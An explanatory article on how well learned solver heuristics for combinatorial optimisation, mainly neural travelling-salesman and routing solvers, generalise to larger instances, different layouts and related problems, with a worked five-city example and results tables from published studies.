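# Do learned solver heuristics work on problem domains they were not trained on, and how can this be tested fairly?

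## What is a learned solver heuristic, and what counts as an unseen domain?

A learned solver heuristic is a rule for solving hard optimisation problems, produced by training or automated search rather than by a human designer. The problems are combinatorial, meaning that a solver has to pick the best arrangement from a finite but very large set, such as the possible orders of stops for a delivery van or timetables for the machines in a workshop. Exact methods guarantee the best arrangement but may take impractically long, while heuristics give up that guarantee to run faster. In 2015 researchers began to replace hand-written routing rules with deep neural networks, and *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted 344 such methods by November 2025.

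Most of these methods learn from one narrow family of cases, very often the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which asks for the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. They do well on cases like those in training. On maps of 100 cities scattered uniformly at random, four of the solvers that Ba and colleagues compared found tours within 0.003 per cent of the length of those found by LKH-3, a leading hand-designed heuristic. How well they do on other cases is much less settled, partly because "other" can mean a larger map or a different problem, such as scheduling a factory.

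An instance is one concrete case, such as a particular map. A problem, such as TSP, is the set of all instances that share an objective and constraints. A domain is a group of related problems, such as routing or scheduling.

### Five cities

In this example, five cities have coordinates in kilometres: A at (0, 12), B at (0, 0), C at (5, 0), D at (16, 0) and E at (−9, 0). The distance between each pair of cities is a whole number.

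| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 13 | 20 | 15 |
| B | | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| C | | | 11 | 14 |
| D | | | | 25 |

Nearest neighbour, one of the oldest TSP heuristics, always moves to the closest unvisited city. From A it goes to B (12 km), then to C (5 km), then to D (11 km). Only E is left, 25 km away, and returning from E to A adds 15 km. The whole tour is 68 km long.

Five cities allow only 12 different tours, few enough to check by hand. The shortest is A–E–B–C–D–A, at 15 + 9 + 5 + 11 + 20 = 60 kilometres. (At 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and checking them one by one is hopeless.) The optimality gap expresses the difference as a share of the optimum:

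gap = (68 − 60) / 60 = 13.3 per cent.

Nobody knows the optimum for large instances, so the best known value is used instead. In maximisation problems, the gap is how far a solution's value falls below the optimum or best known value.

Nearest neighbour usually does worse than this. Ba and colleagues measured gaps of 24 to 25 per cent on random maps of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cities, and 26 per cent over 228 benchmark instances, including national maps and chip designs. The gap barely changes, probably because nobody fitted the rule to any particular kind of map. A learned rule starts from much smaller gaps, but it has been fitted to the maps it was trained on.

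### Four forms, and what each one stores

Learned heuristics take four forms. Only what was learned and saved to disk by the end of training can carry over to a new domain.

The most common form builds a solution step by step, as nearest neighbour does, with a neural network in place of the distance rule. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, gave the standard design. An encoder turns each city's two coordinates into a list of 128 numbers and mixes the lists over several layers, so that each comes to reflect the city's surroundings. A decoder combines the lists for the first city of the tour, the latest city and the map as a whole, and assigns every city a probability of coming next. A mask, i.e. a hand-written rule that sets forbidden moves to probability zero, excludes the cities already visited. The probability of a whole tour π on an instance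 s is the product over its steps:

p(π | s) = p(π₁ | s) × p(π₂ | s, π₁) × … × p(πₙ | s, π₁, …, πₙ₋₁).

Training adjusts the network's weights until short tours become more probable, and everything it learns is stored in those weights. The similar networks in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) have about 350,000 of them. The mask, the decoder's choice of inputs and the objective are ordinary code. Kool and colleagues rewrote that code for vehicle routing and several other problems, and trained new weights for each. Their results show that one architecture suits many problems, but they are no evidence that weights learned on one problem work on another.

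Greedy decoding turns the probabilities into a single tour by taking the most probable city at every step. Sampling draws each city at random according to the probabilities, repeats the whole construction many times and keeps the shortest tour. On 100-city maps, Kool and colleagues report a gap of 4.53 per cent for greedy decoding and 2.26 per cent for the best of 1,280 samples. Sampling increased the time for 10,000 maps from six seconds to an hour.

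Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, instead ran greedy decoding once from every starting city, on flipped and rotated copies of the map as well. They reached a gap of 0.14 per cent with the same network design and a new training method. In the five-city example, nearest neighbour finds the 60-kilometre tour from B, C, D or E, so trying all five starts cuts the gap from 13.3 per cent to zero with no change to the rule. Even thirty tours drawn at random would include the best one with a probability of about 93 per cent. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the decoding mode and the number of attempts.

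A network can also score all the connections at once. In *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019) trained one on a million solved maps for each size. For every pair of cities, it outputs the probability that the best tour links them directly. The table of these probabilities is called a heatmap. For the five cities, the heatmap has ten entries, and a perfect network would put a 1 on A–E, E–B, B–C, C–D and D–A.

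A separate search has to build a valid tour from the heatmap, because the highest-scoring links may not form one. Suppose a network has learned only that short links are likely. Its top five entries are B–C, B–E, C–D, A–B and A–C, which give B and C three links each and D and E only one, whereas a tour gives every city two. For this search, Joshi and colleagues (2019) used beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial tours in parallel.

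Newer heatmap solvers are diffusion models, which learn to restore a damaged solution. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version in which training hides some links of an optimal tour and the network learns to predict them. To solve a new map, the solver starts with every link hidden and fills them in over several rounds, producing a new heatmap each time. It then improves the result with 2-opt, a classical procedure that replaces two links with a shorter pair. Training again stores only the network's weights. Beam search and 2-opt are not learned, but they can repair a poor heatmap, so the network may get credit for improvements they made.

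Other systems keep a complete classical solver and replace one decision inside it. Ba and colleagues describe NeuroLKH as replacing the hand-made rule by which LKH picks candidate links with a learned one. Exact solvers split a problem into smaller ones and discard those that provably cannot contain the optimum. The decision replaced in these solvers is usually branching, the choice of which variable to split on, and in 2019 Gasse and colleagues trained a network to make it. *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design* (2025) classifies this work as a hybrid of neural models and classical algorithms. Training produces the weights of a scoring network and leaves the rest of the solver unchanged. A bad branching rule slows the solver but cannot make the final answer wrong if the solver runs to the end, so tests of such rules tend to compare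 solving times or the number of subproblems.

The learned object can also be a program. *G-LNS* (2026) distinguishes language models that output solutions directly from those that design heuristics, and places FunSearch and EoH, which evolve program code, in the second group. In *Dream-COP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes and revises code such as the function that picks the next city within a fixed TSP construction procedure. The stored result is source code that a person can read.

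Dream-COP also stores a second piece of code, a policy that decides which draft to revise next, when to start a new line of drafts and when to stop. The policy guides the writing of programs that solve routing problems but does not solve them itself, and the language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Xu and colleagues review systems from other groups that train the language model on the scores of its programs, so the stored result includes new model weights.

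Chacón Sartori, García and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable knowledge graphs with executable learned operators for algorithm design*, store three separate layers: a map of which types of step may follow which, a pool of runnable operators for those steps, and learned weights on the transitions. Because the layers are separate, one can ask which of them carries over to an unseen domain.

### From a larger map to a different domain

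A test is in-distribution if its instances come from the same source as the training instances, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ in size, layout, constraints, problem or domain. Because OOD covers so many kinds of shift, anyone making a claim about OOD performance needs to say which kind they mean. The five shifts below are ordered from mild to severe by how much of the problem statement changes.

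A change in problem size is the smallest shift from the training problems. An encoder like the one described above applies the same formula to every city, so it can run on 50 cities or 5,000 with the same weights. In 2020, Joshi and colleagues trained on maps of 20 to 50 cities and tested on maps of up to 200. In 2026, Davidovitch and colleagues worked with up to 10,000 nodes.

A layout shift changes how the cities are arranged. Training maps usually scatter them evenly over a square, while real maps have clusters, coastlines or the regular rows of a circuit board. Benchmark collections tend to change size and layout together, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. *MixRoute* (2026) avoids this by keeping every test at size 100 and separating changes in the coordinates from changes specific to a problem's constraints.

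Added constraints turn TSP into a different problem. Suppose A is a depot, each of the other four cities orders one pallet, and the van can carry two. The best plan is now two rounds, A–E–B–A (36 kilometres) and A–C–D–A (44 kilometres), for a total of 80 kilometres. This plan keeps four of the five links in the best TSP tour, so a network that recognises good links could still help. But the first layer of a TSP-trained network accepts only two numbers per city, and order size would be a third. Someone must either add an untrained input for order size or leave it out of the network's input and use the mask to enforce the van's limit. Tightening a constraint that was already present in training is a much milder change, which Ba and colleagues class with changes in size and layout as a shift within one problem.

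A new objective changes which solutions are good. Suppose each city other than A offers one prize and the tour may not exceed 45 kilometres. The best tour, A–E–B–C–A, is 42 kilometres long, collects three prizes and leaves out D. TSP training never rewards leaving out a city. *Boosting Cross-problem Generalization in Diffusion-Based Neural Combinatorial Solver via Inference Time Adaptation* (2025) applies heatmap networks trained on TSP to two such problems and guides them with formulas written for each new objective.

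Chacón Sartori and colleagues apply a procedure learned on the travelling salesman problem (TSP) to new domains, namely job-shop scheduling, quadratic assignment and linear ordering. These problems have no cities, and they share with TSP only that a solver can write a solution as an ordering of items.

These are the target problems that recur in the literature on transfer:

- Capacitated vehicle routing: serve every customer's demand from a depot with vehicles of limited capacity, over the least total distance.
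- Orienteering: collect the largest total prize on a tour from the depot and back that stays within a length limit.
- Prize-collecting TSP: collect at least a set total prize while minimising tour length plus penalties for the cities left out.
- Job-shop scheduling: each job needs certain machines in its own fixed order, and each machine handles one job at a time; finish the last job as early as possible.
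- Flow-shop scheduling: the same aim, with every job passing through the machines in the same order.
- Quadratic assignment: give each facility its own location so that the sum of traffic times distance over all pairs is smallest.
- Linear ordering: rank items so that the scores for placing one item ahead of another add up to the most.
- Knapsack: choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.
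- Bin packing: fit items into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible; in the online version they arrive one at a time.
- Maximum independent set: find the largest set of nodes in a network of which no two share a link.

The ranking of shifts does not predict how much each one will reduce performance. A hundredfold increase in size may well reduce it more than a loose capacity limit does. The categories also overlap. Orienteering, for example, has both a new objective and a length constraint.

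### Zero-shot use, fine-tuning and design with feedback

A heuristic's contact with the target before the test matters as much as the shift. Zero-shot transfer means using the heuristic on the new target without changing its learned parts. Chacón Sartori and colleagues define this strictly, requiring the stored snapshot to stay frozen, with no retraining of transition weights, no new operators and no calls to a language model while it runs. The only addition for the target is a "binding", which is code that evaluates a candidate solution, checks that it is valid and copies it. Somebody must still describe the new problem, and looser definitions allow more information about the target. For example, a formula that steers a TSP network towards prizes changes no weights but adds human knowledge of the target.

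Fine-tuning continues the training on target instances. Davidovitch and colleagues first train on small maps with known optimal tours, then continue at the target size with tour length as the only signal, which avoids having to solve large maps for training. They call this size generalisation, although the network has trained on maps of the test size. A more extreme variant, active search, trains on the test instances themselves. In 2020, Joshi and colleagues plotted zero-shot use, fine-tuning and active search separately for 200-city maps. They used 1.28 million additional maps for fine-tuning and the 1,280 test maps for active search.

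Design with feedback is easier to overlook because it may change no network weights. Dream-COP scores each draft program on a development set from the target problem and uses the score to guide the next draft. A design set is a collection of target instances like this one, on which a heuristic may be tried and revised before the final test. Xu and colleagues transfer a search policy from one problem to another, but the solving program is written afresh with feedback from the new problem.

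Authors use "generalisation" for zero-shot use, fine-tuning and design with feedback, but good results in each support different claims. A good zero-shot result can show that the stored content itself works on the target if it beats the floor, which is the same system with the learned part removed or left unadapted. The recovered fraction measures how well the heuristic works, as the share of the gap between the floor and a specialist that it closes. A specialist is a solver trained or tuned on the target problem at the target size and distribution. Success after fine-tuning supports the claim that earlier training was a useful starting point only if training from scratch with the same effort does worse. A good result from design with feedback is evidence that the design process can produce a strong heuristic when it may test its drafts on the target, but it is only weak evidence of how a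 finished heuristic from TSP would have done there.

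## Does a solver trained on TSP hold up on larger or differently arranged TSP instances?

Changes in size and layout are the mildest shifts, and a network that fails on them is unlikely to work well on a different problem such as factory scheduling. POMO, a constructive solver from 2020 that later work often uses as a baseline, fails on larger instances. At ten times its training size, it builds longer tours than the nearest-neighbour heuristic. Newer solvers hold up far better, including some trained on at most 100 cities, but they need more computing time, more training data or built-in assumptions about routing.

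### How POMO picks the next city

As in Kool and colleagues' design, POMO's encoder runs once per map and gives each city a list of numbers, called its embedding. At every step the decoder combines the embeddings of the first and the latest city into a query vector q. It compares q with a key vector kᵢ for each city i. Gao, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Neural Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems*, give the score of city i as

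uᵢ = C × tanh(q · kᵢ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The product q · kᵢ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The tanh function squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and the constant C, typically 10, stretches it again. The mask sets the scores of visited cities to minus infinity, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

The solver's weights can be applied to TSP instances of any size, but they were trained on instances of one size, and the values that go into the solver's formulas change as instances get larger.

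One cause is density, since the cities lie in a unit square and adding more leaves less space between them. On a random map, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is roughly 0.5/√n, which is 0.07 for 50 cities and 0.02 for 500. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, point out that testing on larger maps therefore changes the distribution even when the rule for placing cities stays the same. The decoder has to choose between candidates whose coordinates are closer together than almost any pair in training.

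Attention adds a second problem. Each attention layer replaces a city's vector with an average over all cities, weighted by a softmax too. If one important neighbour scores 4 points higher than every other city, it receives 53 per cent of the weight among 50 cities but only 10 per cent among 500. Unless the gaps between scores grow with the number of cities, the other cities increasingly determine the average.

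Finally, the embeddings never change during construction. After the solver has visited 400 of 500 cities, the remaining problem has only 100 cities in an odd shape, but the solver still uses embeddings computed from the full map. *MiLoop* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such embeddings static and links them to a substantial loss of solution quality on maps much larger than those in training.

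### From 50 cities to 500

Xu and colleagues ran POMO as a baseline for programs written by language models. They used 1,000 test maps per size and measured gaps relative to LKH.

| Cities | POMO gap (%) | Nearest neighbour gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 24.9 |
| 200 | 20.4 | 25.7 |
| 500 | 46.1 | 25.9 |

The POMO weights were trained on 50-city maps, so only the first row is in-distribution. At 200 cities, POMO has lost most of its lead. At 500 cities, its tours are on average 16 per cent longer than nearest neighbour's.

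The comparison is fair in that both methods built a single tour from the same starting city, but POMO was designed to use many starting cities and flipped copies of each map, and it does worse without them. Using eight copies of each map, *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a gap of 0.67 per cent for weights trained on 50-city maps and tested on 100-city maps, against 3.0 per cent in the table. The 46 per cent figure is therefore specific to one set of weights and one decoding mode. Training on smaller maps still hurt performance, since weights trained on 100-city maps had a gap of only 0.13 per cent on the same test maps.

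### What the early controlled tests showed

In 2020 there was a case for training on small maps. Joshi and colleagues trained a network directly on 200-city maps, and after 12.8 million maps and 500 hours it still did worse than furthest insertion, a hand-written rule that repeatedly adds the city farthest from the partial tour. Within the same budget, networks trained on 20 to 50 cities did better on 200-city maps than that network, but they did not beat furthest insertion either. In a separate comparison using beam search, only a network trained on 100-city maps beat it.

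Joshi and colleagues swapped one component of the network at a time, including how it combines signals from neighbouring cities. They connected each city to the nearest 20 per cent of the others, which means 10 neighbours on a 50-city map and 40 on a 200-city map. A network that sums the signals from all neighbours therefore receives about four times as much input on the larger map. Taking the sum, the mean or the maximum made no difference at 20 to 50 cities. On larger maps, the sum did worse than a network that ignored neighbours altogether, while the mean and the maximum held up better.

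Normalisation failed in a similar way. The standard method rescales signals using averages stored during training, and on larger maps this worked worse than not rescaling at all. Recomputing the averages from the test maps helped, although Joshi and colleagues called both this and the maximum "temporary hacks". Training on a mix of map sizes helped only for sizes within that range. Tests on maps like those used in training would have revealed almost none of this.

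Two years later, Liu and colleagues widened the comparison to include random maps, clustered maps and three collections of real instances, with up to 10,000 cities. DACT, a network that learns which links of an existing tour to exchange, had a gap of 27.5 per cent on 100-city maps when trained on 50-city maps, against 0.66 per cent when trained on 100-city maps. A solver that improves a finished tour can therefore still do poorly on larger maps if a network chooses the moves. Liu and colleagues left POMO and DACT out of the tests at 500 cities and above because they scaled too poorly. On small random maps, though, POMO matched the quality of classical solvers with at most about a tenth of the time and energy.

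### What has improved since

Several later solvers still train on small maps but do much better on large ones. Gao and colleagues compared some of them on TSPLIB, a standard collection of real and industrial instances. Their own solver, ELG, adds a second network that takes only nearby cities as input. Omni-POMO uses meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that a little further training adapts them to new data. LEHD and BQ recompute the embeddings of the remaining cities at every step.

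| Solver | Training maps | Gap (%), up to 200 cities | Gap (%), 201 to 1,002 cities | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 100 cities, uniform | 3.07 | 13.35 | 0.41 |
| Omni-POMO | 50 to 200 cities, uniform and clustered | 1.74 | 7.47 | 0.34 |
| ELG | 100 cities, uniform | 1.12 | 5.90 | 0.63 |
| LEHD | 100 cities, uniform | 2.03 | 3.12 | 1.28 |
| BQ | 100 cities, uniform | 1.62 | 2.39 | 2.85 |
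| LKH-3 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24 |

POMO had some help in reaching its 13.35 per cent gap. Gao and colleagues stopped its training early, when it did best on 200-city maps, because longer training made it worse on large ones. POMO, Omni-POMO and ELG also solved eight flipped or rotated copies of each map. Even so, BQ's gap on the larger instances is less than a fifth of POMO's.

**Local policies.** ELG's second network receives only the nearest unvisited cities, described by their direction and distance from the current city. It divides each distance by the largest in the group, so a neighbourhood on a 1,000-city map looks much like one on a 100-city map. ELG adds the resulting scores to POMO's and subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. This takes about 50 per cent longer than POMO alone. It also reduces the gap on uniform 100-city maps from 0.40 to 0.22 per cent.

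ELG relies on the assumption that the best next city is usually close by. This fails in the five-city example, where the shortest tour links A to E and D, the two cities farthest from it. Such links are rare on large maps, but every tour may need a few, so ELG has good reason to keep the global network and to penalise distant cities instead of forbidding them. The assumption also has no obvious equivalent in problems without distances. Size still affects ELG's results. On four real vehicle-routing instances with 3,000 to 7,000 customers, its gaps were between 11 and 22 per cent, although POMO's were between 75 and 159 per cent.

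BQ and LEHD recompute their embeddings after every move, treating the remaining cities as a new, smaller problem. This keeps the embeddings matched to the cities that are left, but it takes a lot of computation. A standard attention layer compares every city with every other, so one pass over 1,000 cities takes a million comparisons. Repeating the pass for 999 cities, then 998 and so on brings the total to about 330 million. Both solvers also learn from solved examples, which have to be produced before training.

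Zhou and colleagues try to make this cheaper. Their solver, MiLoop, keeps a memory vector m for each city and updates it at every step:

new m = (1 − g) × m + g × h,

where h is the newly computed embedding and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1, set separately for each number in the vector. A gate near 0 keeps the old value and a gate near 1 replaces it. Because earlier work carries over, the network needs fewer attention layers than the usual six or so. MiLoop also rescales the coordinates of the remaining cities at each step, so that they resemble a training map, and it needs no solved examples. After training on uniform 100-city maps only, it produced solutions that Zhou and colleagues describe as high-quality on instances of up to 10 million nodes, across four problems. That is 100,000 times the training size, and in 2020 researchers were struggling with a factor of four.

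Running at that size is part of the achievement, since solvers that compare all pairs of cities run out of memory on much smaller instances. But it does not show that the gap stays constant over the whole range.

Davidovitch and colleagues state that diffusion solvers fail outside their training sizes, so they fine-tune theirs on large maps. The fine-tuned solver gave better routes for the time spent than other learned solvers, and at short run times it also beat the remaining competitors. This is a strong practical result, but it provides little evidence about whether the original small-map weights transfer.

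Training on more maps of the same size can also improve results on larger ones. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares the same network after training on 1 million and on 10 million maps of 100 cities. The larger training set gave better results on maps of 200, 500 and 1,000 cities. The final training set had 60 million maps, each with a tour from the exact solver Concorde. Generating that many tours is feasible for 100-city TSP, which can be solved exactly in little time, but much less so for problems without a fast exact solver.

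### Does layout matter when size stays fixed?

TSPLIB is one of the collections that change size and layout together, which can make test results badly misleading. In *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on 50-city maps and tested it on TSPLIB instances of up to 1,400 cities. They found a correlation of 0.907 between an instance's size and its gap, so a test like this mostly measures the effect of size.

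TSPLib50 is a set of 10,000 test maps, each made of 50 points drawn at random from a TSPLIB instance. The maps keep the original's large-scale pattern of clusters and empty space, and have as many cities as the training maps. They probably lose some finer structure, though. For example, 50 holes drawn from a circuit board with a thousand will rarely show the regular rows of the original, so TSPLib50 may understate how unusual real layouts are.

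On TSPLib50, a network trained on uniform maps had an average gap of 2.5 per cent, but the gap was 33 per cent on the worst 0.5 per cent of maps. The difficult maps that Li and colleagues inspected had large empty areas between groups of cities, and the tours often crossed themselves, which a simple 2-opt pass would fix. A delivery firm that plans thousands of routes a day may care more about the rare bad routes than about the average.

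Li and colleagues compared two ways of varying the training maps. An existing method, the hardness-adaptive curriculum, starts from uniform maps and shifts the cities slightly to make the current network do worse. The shift is typically only about 2 per cent of the square's side, so the maps remain close to uniform. Their method, COGS, first trains a generative model on maps with clusters of varying size, then draws new maps from it and applies the same kind of shifts.

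| Training maps | Average gap on TSPLib50 (%) | Gap on the worst 0.5 per cent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.50 | 33.2 |
| Uniform, shifted to be harder | 1.82 | 13.4 |
| COGS | 1.83 | 9.9 |

COGS improves the worst cases without changing the average. Much of the gain comes simply from including clusters in the training data. Training directly on the hand-designed clustered maps, with no generative model, gave a gap of 11.1 per cent on the worst cases. At this size, training takes only a few hours on one graphics processor. But someone has to guess which layouts will turn up, and some guesses will be wrong. On another clustered test distribution, COGS still had a gap of 70 per cent on the worst 1 per cent of maps, down from 220 per cent with the older curriculum.

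Training on varied layouts can also reduce accuracy on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of POMO on uniform 100-city maps. The gap was 0.13 per cent after training on uniform maps, 0.92 per cent after training on clustered ones and 0.24 per cent after training on half of each. Mixed training therefore avoided most of the loss from training on the wrong layout, but its gap was still nearly double that of training on uniform maps alone. Differences in training data also make it harder to tell why one solver beats another. Omni-POMO beat POMO on TSPLIB, but it had also trained on more sizes and layouts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from meta-learning.

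Classical solvers can also do worse on instances unlike those they were tuned on. Liu and colleagues tuned LKH's settings automatically on generated maps, and on new maps of the same kind its gap fell by a factor of two in one test and 40 or more in three others. The benefit was unreliable on real instances. The version tuned on a mixture of uniform and clustered maps found the optimum less often than any other version of LKH in the test, including the untuned one. The drop in performance was still much smaller than for the neural solvers. EAX, a genetic algorithm with its default settings, did best on 22 of the 30 real instances.

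Training a network on the same set of locations it will be tested on does not always improve its TSP results. Thyssens and colleagues fixed a large set of locations, often 10,000, and drew both training and test maps of 100 cities from it, a situation similar to that of a delivery firm with regular customers. They compared this with training on maps generated afresh by the same placement rule. Across the three solvers they trained both ways, the fixed locations gave better results in seven of twelve comparisons, but worse results for all three on a clustered layout modelled on real customers.

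LKH stayed ahead on TSP in every test except one, which had a limit of 0.7 seconds per map and which BQ won by 0.01 per cent. Thyssens and colleagues measured gaps relative to LKH, so a small gap could mean that LKH's own solutions were poor. That is unlikely here, because Liu and colleagues found LKH within 0.005 per cent of the optimum on both uniform and clustered maps of this size. The neural results are also partly due to simulated annealing, a classical search method that the constructive solvers ran in their leftover time.

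### Proposing several moves before choosing one

When the layout of a TSP instance changes, a network may still shortlist reasonable moves but rank the wrong one first. *ASAP* (Fang, Weng and Ban, 2025) builds on this idea by using a proposal policy to pick a few promising moves and a selection policy to choose among them. On a new distribution, it freezes the proposal policy and fine-tunes only the selection policy, which has far fewer options to learn about.

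Fang and colleagues' direct evidence for the shortlist comes from packing boxes into a container. They used a long tree search to estimate the best move and checked whether a trained network had ranked it among its top three. On shifted data, the network had done so more than 65 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the estimated best move is missing from the shortlist, so no selection policy can choose it. They also report that the full method improves existing solvers on TSP and vehicle routing.

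They also prove that two stages can beat one even if both use the same policy, as long as that policy is better than guessing. Suppose the policy gives the best of four moves a probability of 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each. If two different moves are drawn, the best one is among them 70 per cent of the time. When it is, choosing between the two in proportion to their probabilities picks it two times out of three. The chance of picking the best move therefore rises from 40 to 47 per cent.

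This gain depends on drawing moves at random. Under greedy decoding, a policy that ranks the wrong city first will shortlist that city and then choose it. A greedy solver can therefore improve only if its selection policy differs from the original policy. ASAP trains the selection policy further, including on the new distribution when it adapts.

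## Can a TSP-trained network solve other routing problems without retraining?

A network trained only on TSP can solve some close relatives of TSP without retraining if hand-written code supplies the new objective while the network runs. Other solvers cover many more routing problems, but they are trained on a mix of problems that includes TSP.

A TSP network accepts only coordinates, which is the main obstacle to using it on other routing problems. A mask can remove moves that break a rule such as a length limit, but it cannot rank the moves that remain. In orienteering, the network will give two customers in similar positions similar scores even if one offers ten times the prize. Researchers can supply the missing information by steering the network with a formula, training it on a richer input format, or rewriting the new problem as a TSP.

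### Steering the network with a formula

TSP training is relevant to orienteering and prize-collecting TSP because both contain a TSP as a subproblem. Once a solver has decided which cities to visit, the prizes and penalties are fixed, and the best route is the shortest tour through those cities. In the five-city example with a limit of 45 kilometres, the best orienteering tour, A–E–B–C–A, is also the shortest tour through A, B, C and E.

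In *Boosting Cross-problem Generalization in Diffusion-Based Neural Combinatorial Solver via Inference Time Adaptation*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues analyse the choice of which cities to visit through the distance saved by leaving some out. Leaving out D shortens the tour from 60 to 42 kilometres, a saving of 18. Leaving out B saves nothing, because B lies on the straight line from E to C. If the penalty for missing D is equivalent to 10 kilometres, the other penalties are high and there is no minimum prize, the solver should skip D, for a total cost of 42 + 10 = 52 instead of 60.

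Their method, DIFU-Ada, uses the TSP-trained weights of Sun and Yang's *DIFUSCO* (2023), a diffusion solver, and leaves them unchanged. The current solution is a table x with one entry per possible link, which starts as random noise. Each step has four parts:

1. The TSP network reads the noisy table and the coordinates and predicts the finished tour, as a probability x̂ for every link.
2. A hand-written formula φ computes what this prediction would cost in the new problem.
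3. The solver calculates the gradient of φ, i.e. how much the cost would change if each link became slightly more probable.
4. It shifts the link probabilities towards lower cost and draws a less noisy table from them.

For prize-collecting TSP, the formula is

φ = Σ wₑxₑ + Σ pᵥ(1 − yᵥ) + a term for missing the minimum prize,

where wₑ is the length of link e, xₑ is 1 if the tour uses that link, pᵥ is the penalty for missing city v, and yᵥ is 1 if the tour visits it. For orienteering, φ is minus the total prize, plus a term for exceeding the length limit. The paper prints the constraint term as −μ log(−g), where g is never negative. This has no finite value, so anyone reimplementing the method must choose another penalty.

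The update combines the new cost with what the network learned from TSP:

dx = [−f(x, t) + g(t)² × (∇ log p(x | G′) − τ ∇φ(x̂; G′))] dt + g(t) dw.

Here G′ is the new instance and p is the TSP-trained model. The term ∇ log p pushes the table towards good TSP tours, and −τ ∇φ pushes it towards low cost in the new problem, with τ setting the strength of that push. The functions f and g(t) describe how noise was added during training, which determines how to remove it. This g is unrelated to the g in the constraint term. The last term adds a little fresh noise. The formula treats links as continuous quantities, so for yes-or-no links the solver uses the same combination of the two pushes to adjust each link's probability.

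In effect, the solver multiplies the TSP model's probability of a solution by exp(−τφ). Skipping D lowers the cost φ by 8, so with τ = 0.1 the tour without D becomes exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2 times as probable relative to the full tour. If the TSP model assigns the tour without D a thousandth of the full tour's probability, the full tour will still be far more probable after this adjustment.

This may be why guidance alone was often not enough in preliminary experiments. DIFU-Ada therefore revises its solution 100 times, each time adding five steps' worth of noise and removing it in a single guided step. The solution can then move gradually from a TSP tour towards a good solution of the new problem. Repeating the full denoising process each time would take five to ten times as long. Finally, greedy decoding builds a tour from the most probable links.

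Lei and colleagues tested 10,000 instances per problem and size, using weights trained on TSP maps of the same size. In the results below, DIFUSCO runs without guidance. DIFU-Ada uses the ideas of gradient guidance and re-noising from T2T, a TSP solver.

| Problem | Cities | DIFUSCO gap (%) | T2T gap (%) | DIFU-Ada gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-collecting TSP | 20 | 19.21 | 14.82 | 4.20 |
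| Prize-collecting TSP | 50 | 15.97 | 9.38 | 3.57 |
| Prize-collecting TSP | 100 | 32.31 | 21.92 | 9.61 |
| Orienteering | 20 | 12.48 | 8.51 | 3.11 |
| Orienteering | 50 | 13.45 | 9.09 | 4.63 |
| Orienteering | 100 | 20.02 | 14.70 | 8.06 |

The improvement takes little extra time. Prize-collecting instances with 100 cities took 2.7 seconds each instead of 2.0. The 20-city gaps are measured against exact solutions, but the 50- and 100-city gaps are measured against a strong heuristic, so the true gaps at those sizes may be somewhat larger.

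Unguided DIFUSCO is also a weak baseline. On prize-collecting TSP with 100 cities, its average cost is 7.85, while the shortest tour of all 100 cities on a random map averages 7.76. It probably visits nearly every city, as TSP requires, so a method can beat it just by skipping a few well-chosen cities.

The ablations support both additions to the TSP solver. The gap shrinks with more re-noising rounds, and the rounds work better with the formula than without it. The constraint weight μ makes little difference. But no ablation replaces the TSP weights with untrained ones, so the experiments don't show how much of the result comes from TSP training and how much from a hundred rounds of search with a formula that describes the target.

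DIFU-Ada also did well on some larger instances. On prize-collecting TSP with 500 cities, its average objective value (lower is better) was 14.5, against 14.4 for the classical solver OR-Tools in a 16-hour run. At 1,000 cities, the averages were 21.7 for DIFU-Ada and 20.6 for OR-Tools. Lei and colleagues also report lower average gaps than several networks trained on the target problems, but that comparison also involves changes in problem size.

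### One input format for many problems

Multi-task routing solvers are single networks trained on several problems at once. Early ones such as MTPOMO and MVMoE treat each problem as capacitated vehicle routing plus any combination of four optional features, which gives 2⁴ = 16 variants. The features are open routes (vehicles need not return to the depot), backhauls (some customers send goods back), a limit on route length, and time windows for deliveries.

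The network has inputs for these features, which are set to zero when a feature is absent. After training on some combinations of features, the network can be used on others. For example, a network trained separately on open routes and on backhauls can accept a problem with both, because every input it needs already has trained weights. But it has not been trained to handle both at once, and it cannot take account of a feature that has no input.

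*URS* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to 110 variants, 99 of which were absent from training. It describes each location with 14 numbers: two coordinates, a random label, six attributes (such as order size, prize and latest arrival time) and five yes-or-no markers (such as whether the location is a depot or a pickup point). The label replaces the coordinates in problems where the distance from A to B can differ from the distance back. The encoder also receives the distances in both directions and, where relevant, a table that pairs pickups with deliveries.

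URS derives 13 flags from these inputs to record which kinds of information the problem uses. A small second network turns the flags into weights for the decoder, so a new combination of flags gets its own decoder without further training. The mask enforces the remaining rules, such as a limit on route length. Unlike URS, adapter-based solvers such as GOAL need fine-tuning for each new problem.

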